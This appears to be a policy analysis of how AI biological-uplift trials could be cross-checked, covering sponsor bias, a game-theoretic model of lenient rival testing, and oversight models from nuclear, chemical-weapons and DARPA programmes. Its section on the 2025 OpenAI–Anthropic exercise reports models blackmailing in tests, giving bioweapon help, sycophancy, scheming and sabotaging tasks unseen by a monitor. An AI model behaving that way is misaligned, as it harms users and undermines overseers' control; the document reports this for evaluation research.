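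Contractors have few possible clients. SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI and also works for Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported SecureBio's 322-question virology benchmark through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. These ties don't seem to have made SecureBio's researchers timid, since their reanalysis of the Boston trial suggested that newer models could give novices more help. A contractor with less standing might be more careful about upsetting its clients.

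### When rivals go easy on each other

Suppose developers A and B test each other's models whenever new ones come out. Each model has a real problem that an honest test would find, such as a large uplift for novices. The tester can report the problem or keep quiet. A report forces the rival to delay or restrict its model, which harms the rival by d and benefits the tester by g. Assume that d is larger than g, since the rival bears all the harm but the tester shares the benefit with other competitors. A's payoffs are as follows.

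| | B reports | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | g − d | g |
| A keeps quiet | −d | 0 |

A gains g by reporting, whatever B does. If they test each other only once, both report, and both end up worse off than if neither had reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the public benefits when the players don't cooperate with each other.

Repetition makes leniency possible. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the current one, and suppose each keeps quiet until the other reports something, then reports in every later round. Keeping quiet is worth 0. Breaking the arrangement is worth g now and g − d in each later round, a total of

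g + δ(g − d)/(1 − δ).

If δ ≥ g/d, this is zero or less, so leniency is stable. With g = 2 and d = 5, each developer has to value the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. Companies that release new models every few months and expect to keep testing each other would easily meet that condition.

Now add a government institute that tests both models and reports each problem with probability q. When it does, the developer loses d and its rival gains g, regardless of what the rival wrote. A rival that kept quiet also loses r, because it looks either incompetent or dishonest. Leniency is now stable only if

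δ ≥ [g + r × q/(1 − q)]/d.

With r = 3 and no institute, leniency is stable only if δ is at least 0.40. That minimum rises to 0.74 if the institute finds 36% of the problems (q = 0.36), and to 1 if it finds half. Since δ is below 1, leniency is unstable whenever the institute finds at least half of the problems. The Boston trial had 36% power to detect a near-doubling of success, so leniency could remain stable with a third trial of that size, but not with one that had 80% power.

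If r is zero, q drops out of the condition. The institute still uncovers problems, but the developers have no more reason to report them than before. This matters for uplift trials because a lenient tester can blame chance when another small trial finds more uplift. That excuse is much weaker for a benchmark that anyone can rerun.

The model leaves out exaggeration, which is the bigger worry if a tester gains more from a harsh report than it loses through retaliation. An institute helps there too, because it can fail to confirm an exaggerated finding. The model also assumes that each developer can see what the other reported, which two rivals could arrange while keeping their reports secret from everyone else.

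### The 2025 exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest real case of competitors checking one another took place in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August. They tested how the models behaved and recruited no novices, so the exercise didn't measure biological uplift.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Both companies used the ordinary developer interface (API), and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to sabotage a task without a monitor noticing.

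Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users cause harm, and in one conversation GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with a biological weapon. That shows that the model would answer, but an uplift trial would have to test whether a novice could use the answer. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In a modified version of a test built around Claude's known problems, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

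OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that both were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and invented more. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming in the tests for it.

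Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic's testing software was built for Claude and put OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar setting, so GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that required the models' private reasoning. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, which may have made the test easier for Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes in one jailbreak test, and after correction Claude did about as well as o3.

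A rival can produce a biased result without meaning to. In Anthropic's sabotage test, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how well each model worked with their software. A poor setup therefore made a competitor's models look safer. The same would happen in an uplift trial if the second team didn't know how to get good answers from the model.

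It's hard to tell whether the companies went easy on each other. Their reports contain real criticism, and Anthropic's praise for o3 didn't serve its own commercial interest. But the stakes were low, because the models were already public and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, which is sensible but also lets each side see how harsh the other intends to be. An institute that repeated some of the tests could have helped to show whether the companies had softened their findings.

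Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standardised tools, which it thought the US and UK institutes could help provide. A human trial would be much harder to arrange.

### Plans for another round

The two companies have since discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, places the discussions earlier in the year and adds that the deal would have excluded unreleased models.

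Reports conflict on what happened next. Rai describes ongoing negotiations, while Ehsan relays a podcast's account that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in the original headline fits the podcast's account better. Either way, excluding unreleased models would have ruled out a check before release, when a developer can most easily change its plans.

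Elon Musk proposed a wider scheme the same month, in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would test one another's models before release. His competitors hadn't agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. With more testers, two companies would find it harder to protect each other.

Musk also said that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a documented warning. That could make developers take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason to avoid being tested and to keep warnings from being written down. Ehsan raises another commercial obstacle, which is that a tester could use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper imitation of it.

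### Sponsors and results in medicine

Drug companies have tested their products against competitors' for decades. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics. Of the 42 reports they found, 33 had a pharmaceutical sponsor. In 90% of the sponsored studies, the reported overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug.

Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them, so the pattern can't be fully explained by companies funding only the comparisons they expect to win. The paper's title describes the circle, in which olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine and quetiapine beats olanzapine. Heres and colleagues identified possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports.

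A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with others. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). They seemed no worse on standard measures of quality, and their blinding was more often satisfactory. A trial can therefore pass the usual checks and still favour its sponsor, for instance by comparing the sponsor's product with a weak alternative. Part of the difference may have an innocent cause, such as companies funding more promising treatments.

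The sponsor of an uplift trial makes similar choices. Deciding how to train participants in the AI arm is like setting a drug's dose, and deciding what resources the control arm gets is like picking the comparison treatment. Having opposing sponsors study the same question could expose bias, as it did with the antipsychotics.

The analogy with drug trials is weaker in one important way, because a small, careless trial is likely to find no significant effect. That result hurts a drug company but helps an AI developer that wants a null result for its own model. The medical figures don't measure the size of the bias in uplift trials, but this difference is a reason to take that bias at least as seriously as the bias in drug trials.

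### Who paid for the Boston trial

The Boston trial had three funders. One was the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers with a stake in the result, and another was Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics. Mixed funding like this is better than money from one developer because the funders' interests partly conflict.

Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or how the team carried it out. The Forum and Sentinel Bio funded the study, and each had one representative on its ten-member advisory board. The board advised on the design and authorised publication. The Forum had announced that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and decide when to release them. Although the other eight members didn't represent these funders, the board wasn't fully independent of them.

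The researchers declared no competing interests, although they disclosed the grants and board seats. They also thanked staff from all six of the Forum's member companies for help designing and running the trial. Some of that help was probably necessary, since developers had to switch off their safety classifiers, but the help still gave companies with a stake in the results several chances to influence the tasks.

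There is little sign that they used those chances to produce a null result. The team planned the trial to detect a large benefit, blinded its analysts and reported the signs of a modest benefit alongside the null main result. Because the main result was null, the trial couldn't show whether the board would have let the team publish a clearly alarming figure. Future teams could reduce that doubt by keeping funders' representatives out of the decision to publish.

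### What the remedies would change

With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, so a contractor doesn't depend on the company whose model it tests and has no motive to please that company in particular. The contractor may still want to please the fund's members, who could all prefer low estimates of uplift. Public or charitable money would help, but only if someone outside the industry also decides who gets the grants.

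Assigning teams to trials by lottery would stop developers from picking a friendly contractor and would weaken leniency among developers that test one another. With five developers assigned at random in each round, the chance of being tested by any particular rival is one in four. If only the company that received a harsh report retaliates, the minimum δ needed to sustain leniency in the earlier example rises from 0.40 to 0.73. However, the developers could still retaliate as a group. Few contractors can run a biological laboratory trial, so each would know it was likely to work for the same client again. Developers would probably also want to exclude rivals that might copy their models.

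Graders who don't know which company made a model can't favour that company when marking. This blinding works better for laboratory samples than for written plans, where style can reveal which model wrote them. In Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise, the automated grader was blinded to the model's identity except in rare cases where the model identified itself. Blinding also can't correct for a task or training session chosen to favour one side.

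Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers take it into account but doesn't remove it. For example, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators embedded in a company shouldn't have other significant business with it. Even readers who know about Accenture's ties to Anthropic can't tell how much to discount a favourable report, especially if the evidence is secret.

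Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Contracts should therefore forbid the most serious conflicts, such as owning shares in the tested company, and require disclosure of the rest.

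A neutral body could approve the trial's design beforehand and its analysis afterwards, so that neither the tested developer nor its rival had the final say. Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed an industry-wide safety standards body, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. If developers funded such a body and chose its leaders, it would have the same conflict as any other industry pool. A government institute has less commercial interest but still needs developers to give it models.

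The evaluator METR may currently be the closest thing to a neutral body. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from a few narrow kinds of information, while SecureBio needs permission. SecureBio, the biology specialist, therefore has weaker protection than METR.

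In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. METR has a role at both companies, so it could act as the third tester in the leniency game, although its access at OpenAI may be too limited for that. METR also has its own conflict of interest in biology because Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Boston trial, works there, so someone else should sign off on a rerun of that trial.

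A neutral body also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC reporting carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the former employees says that colleagues are now afraid to speak. An agreement for reruns could name the staff who may answer the second team's questions and protect them from punishment for doing so.

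For human trials, the best combination is probably a mixed fund, a lottery among teams that don't develop competing models, and approval by people with no stake in the original study. Rivals would supply their models and could comment on the design, but wouldn't run or grade the trial. They could still test each other's models on benchmarks, where an institute can cheaply repeat the work. A developer could refuse to take part in any of this unless the law or a valuable contract required it.

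## Cross-checking in other secret or restricted programmes

Scientists in a few other secret or sensitive fields already check one another's results, and in each case a government, a treaty or a contract gives them a reason to take part. Two American laboratories assess each other's nuclear weapons. Laboratories that may have to identify chemical weapons take regular blind tests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, pays separate teams to validate some of its contractors' biology results.

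### Nuclear weapons

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of American warheads, and a third laboratory, Sandia, handles the non-nuclear parts. The laboratories could test a design by exploding it until the US stopped nuclear tests in 1992. After that, they relied much more on simulations and on reviewing each other's work, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015).

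Every year, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore each write a letter assessing the weapons their laboratory is responsible for. Since 2008, each director has had help from a team at the other laboratory, under a scheme called the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. The director chooses questions about a weapon's safety, reliability or effectiveness. The other laboratory's team answers them using its own computer model of the weapon and reports directly to that director. The director then gets a response from the weapon's designers and uses both in the letter.

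The two teams share their methods and results in full, but they use different software and different assumptions about how materials such as plutonium behave. If their simulations agree anyway, both laboratories have more confidence in the result, and if they disagree, the teams look for the reason. The comparison only works while the methods differ. Some observers told the committee they were worried that both teams could make the same mistake, as the missile-defence programmers did, because staff now move between the laboratories and the government encourages them to share software.

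The scheme was still running in 2020, when Livermore completed its assessments of four warheads and bombs (*LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report*, 2020).

Reviewers have found some important errors. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems spotted a mathematical mistake in a safety signal that Sandia's staff had missed in several in-house reviews, and the US Air Force made changes. Los Alamos and Livermore also settled some long-standing differences over plutonium's behaviour after examining how well each laboratory's approach fitted the data. To study how plutonium ages, both laboratories adopted a method suggested by someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons.

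The National Academies committee found few cases in which a review had led to a major change, and no clear case in which a review had missed a problem. The second finding is only weak evidence that the reviews work, because nobody can explode a warhead to check for problems the reviewers missed. The laboratories also supplied many of the success stories. But the committee thought that much of the benefit comes before a review starts, since designers who recheck their calculations for an expert audience often find their own mistakes. A developer that knew a second team would read its notebooks might take the same care.

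The main burden of cross-checking is staff time. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of which involve somebody from outside the laboratory. In 1996 and 1997, the laboratories tried a much fuller check, in which two separate teams each went through the design, test history and inspection records of the W76 warhead. They later replaced this with smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome. Since these laboratories gave up full duplication despite having a government budget and a shared mission, AI developers are unlikely to keep it up for every model.

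Reviews have gone badly when they affected who won a contest. In the design competition for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting that included military and government officials. Both designs improved, but the laboratories were left with resentment and a mistrust of the government that the committee still noticed years later. The committee recommended that scientists be able to answer criticism among themselves before anyone presents the results to outsiders.

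### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. It sends any samples it collects from the site of a suspected attack to laboratories it has designated. To become and remain designated, a laboratory has to identify chemicals that another laboratory has secretly added to test samples.

Member states' laboratories take turns running the tests. In the 58th environmental test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. The participating laboratories analyse the same material without knowing what is in it, and they have two weeks to comment on a preliminary evaluation. The OPCW then publishes the list of added chemicals and each laboratory's name and grade, so American, Russian, Chinese and Iranian government laboratories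 appear in the same table.

| Grade | Performance |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with enough supporting data |
| B | Missed one |
| C | Missed more than one, but identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that wasn't there, or submitted the report late (marked F*) |

To be designated, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its three most recent tests. It must also hold a recognised accreditation and normally take a test every year. If a designated laboratory fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended.

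In the 58th test, 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). Together, the laboratories lost credit for 28 identifications, 23 of them because the laboratory reported the right chemical but didn't supply enough data to support it. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because none of its evidence was sufficient. Graders of uplift trials could likewise withhold credit from a developer that reports a risk ratio without the counts used to calculate it.

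The 56th test was harder, and only seven of the 24 regular participants earned an A, as OPCW (2025) reported. One laboratory missed the deadline, and the other 16 all failed to report the same chemical. If nobody had known what was in the samples, a count of the results would have favoured the wrong answer by 16 to seven. Chemists wouldn't settle the question by a vote, since one well-documented detection outweighs many failures to find something. But the result shows that most of a field can make the same mistake on a difficult problem, and that comparing results with a known answer reveals the mistake.

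A laboratory that makes an error can't take the next test until it has explained the cause in writing and described what it has done about it. A team that miscodes an uplift trial faces no comparable requirement.

The tests take a lot of work. Participants have 15 days, and in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Britain's Porton Down laboratory described working weekends and long hours to meet the deadline. Porton Down prepared the samples for the 56th test, and the preparation took months of quality checks. At Livermore, the annual test has involved six samples (Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*).

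New kinds of test also take a long time to develop. The OPCW ran seven exercises and a trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024. It completed a second trial test in March 2026, which OPCW (2026) describes as another step towards an official test. Participation is still voluntary and has no effect on a laboratory's designation. A proficiency test for uplift laboratories could probably start with simpler materials, but this history suggests developing it would take longer than a few model releases.

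### DARPA's validation teams

A biological method can work in the laboratory that developed it and fail in another. This is a particular problem for a funder like DARPA, which wants to build on its contractors' results. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Raphael, Sheehan and Vora described how DARPA pays separate teams to validate those results. A contractor therefore knows from the start that another team will check its work.

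*Efforts to enhance reproducibility in a human performance research* describes how one such team worked. The team checked data quality while the contractors were still collecting the data, which exposed experimental errors and helped to improve the process. It also tested the contractors' predictive models on held-back data, a way to detect models that merely fit the quirks of the data their builders had seen. The plan also included an archive for software and data.

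The validators recommend independent teams for research that can't be fully open to outside criticism, which includes most uplift trials. Their account shows that such a team can catch errors, but measuring how much it improves results would require a comparison with similar projects that had no such team. Using a team also costs more than the validators' pay, because DARPA and the contractors both had to help them.

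### Conditions that uplift trials lack

| Programme | Who checks whom | Who can require the check | What the result can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Los Alamos and Livermore check each other | The government agency responsible for both | A second team's simulations and data from old tests |
| Chemical tests | OPCW and assisting laboratories check participants | OPCW, for any laboratory that wants to be designated | The list of chemicals added to the samples |
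| DARPA | A separate team checks the contractors | DARPA, through its contracts | Held-back data and the validators' own checks |
| Uplift trials | Occasionally, a second team checks the first | Usually nobody | Another uncertain estimate |

The National Nuclear Security Administration oversees both nuclear design laboratories, and Congress has authorised and funded their assessments of each other's work. The laboratories' reviewers already have clearances and know most of the relevant secrets. A rival AI developer, by contrast, would learn a great deal from the records of an uplift trial, and a government institute can usually only ask to see them. Existing AI testing agreements also don't clearly cover human trials.

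Some laboratory directors think the nuclear assessments work because nobody wins or loses. The results go only to the director and don't affect funding, so the teams can be frank. Developers might accept a private review on the same terms, and it could correct mistakes before a release. But outsiders would still have to trust the developer's account of the result. As a compromise, the second team could show its findings to the developer's scientists first and publish the main result soon afterwards. The OPCW allows two weeks for comments, which would be enough to clear up most misunderstandings but leave little time for bargaining.

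The nuclear reviews also suggest including outsiders. The reviewer who found the safety-signal error had no experience of weapons systems, and the committee warned that a group of insiders only can overlook subtle weaknesses. The same few people design, review and write standards for many uplift trials, so a second team would benefit from a microbiologist or a clinical statistician who has never worked on such a trial.

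A whole trial is harder to check against a known right answer, because nobody knows how much a model really helps novices. An institute could still check parts of a trial this way. It could send laboratories coded samples of a harmless product, only some of which meet the pass mark. It could give graders written plans containing deliberate mistakes, to see whether their grades are accurate as well as whether they match another team's. It could give analysts invented trial records with a known risk ratio and a few planted coding errors.

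Such tests need a reasonable number of items. If a laboratory classifies all of n samples correctly, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 26% for ten samples and 10% for thirty. Passing would show that a laboratory can measure its samples, but it could still run a trial with unrealistic tasks or poorly trained participants.

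Suspension is a credible threat in the chemical tests because the OPCW has other laboratories to use. Very few organisations can run a trial like the one in Boston, so suspending one might mean a year without a trial. A written explanation of each error is a more practical penalty, and publishing it would let other teams avoid the same mistake.

Paying for validation from the start is the easiest condition to copy, since it needs only a willing funder. In the Boston trial, a validator who had tried the virus production task with the participants' supplies before the first session might have discovered the shortage that later led the team to lower the pass mark. A tenth of the trial's $1.9 million budget, or $190,000, might have paid for someone to do this and later reanalyse the records, but it wouldn't have come close to paying for a rerun.

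DARPA's use of held-back data would also suit Righetti's plan to validate benchmarks against trials. A benchmark can seem to predict uplift because someone chose it after seeing the trial results, so a validator could keep a new trial's results secret until the developer had used its benchmarks to predict them.

A validator who has helped correct problems in a trial may be reluctant to criticise it later. The funder should therefore pay one team to find problems while the trial is running and different people to judge the finished result.
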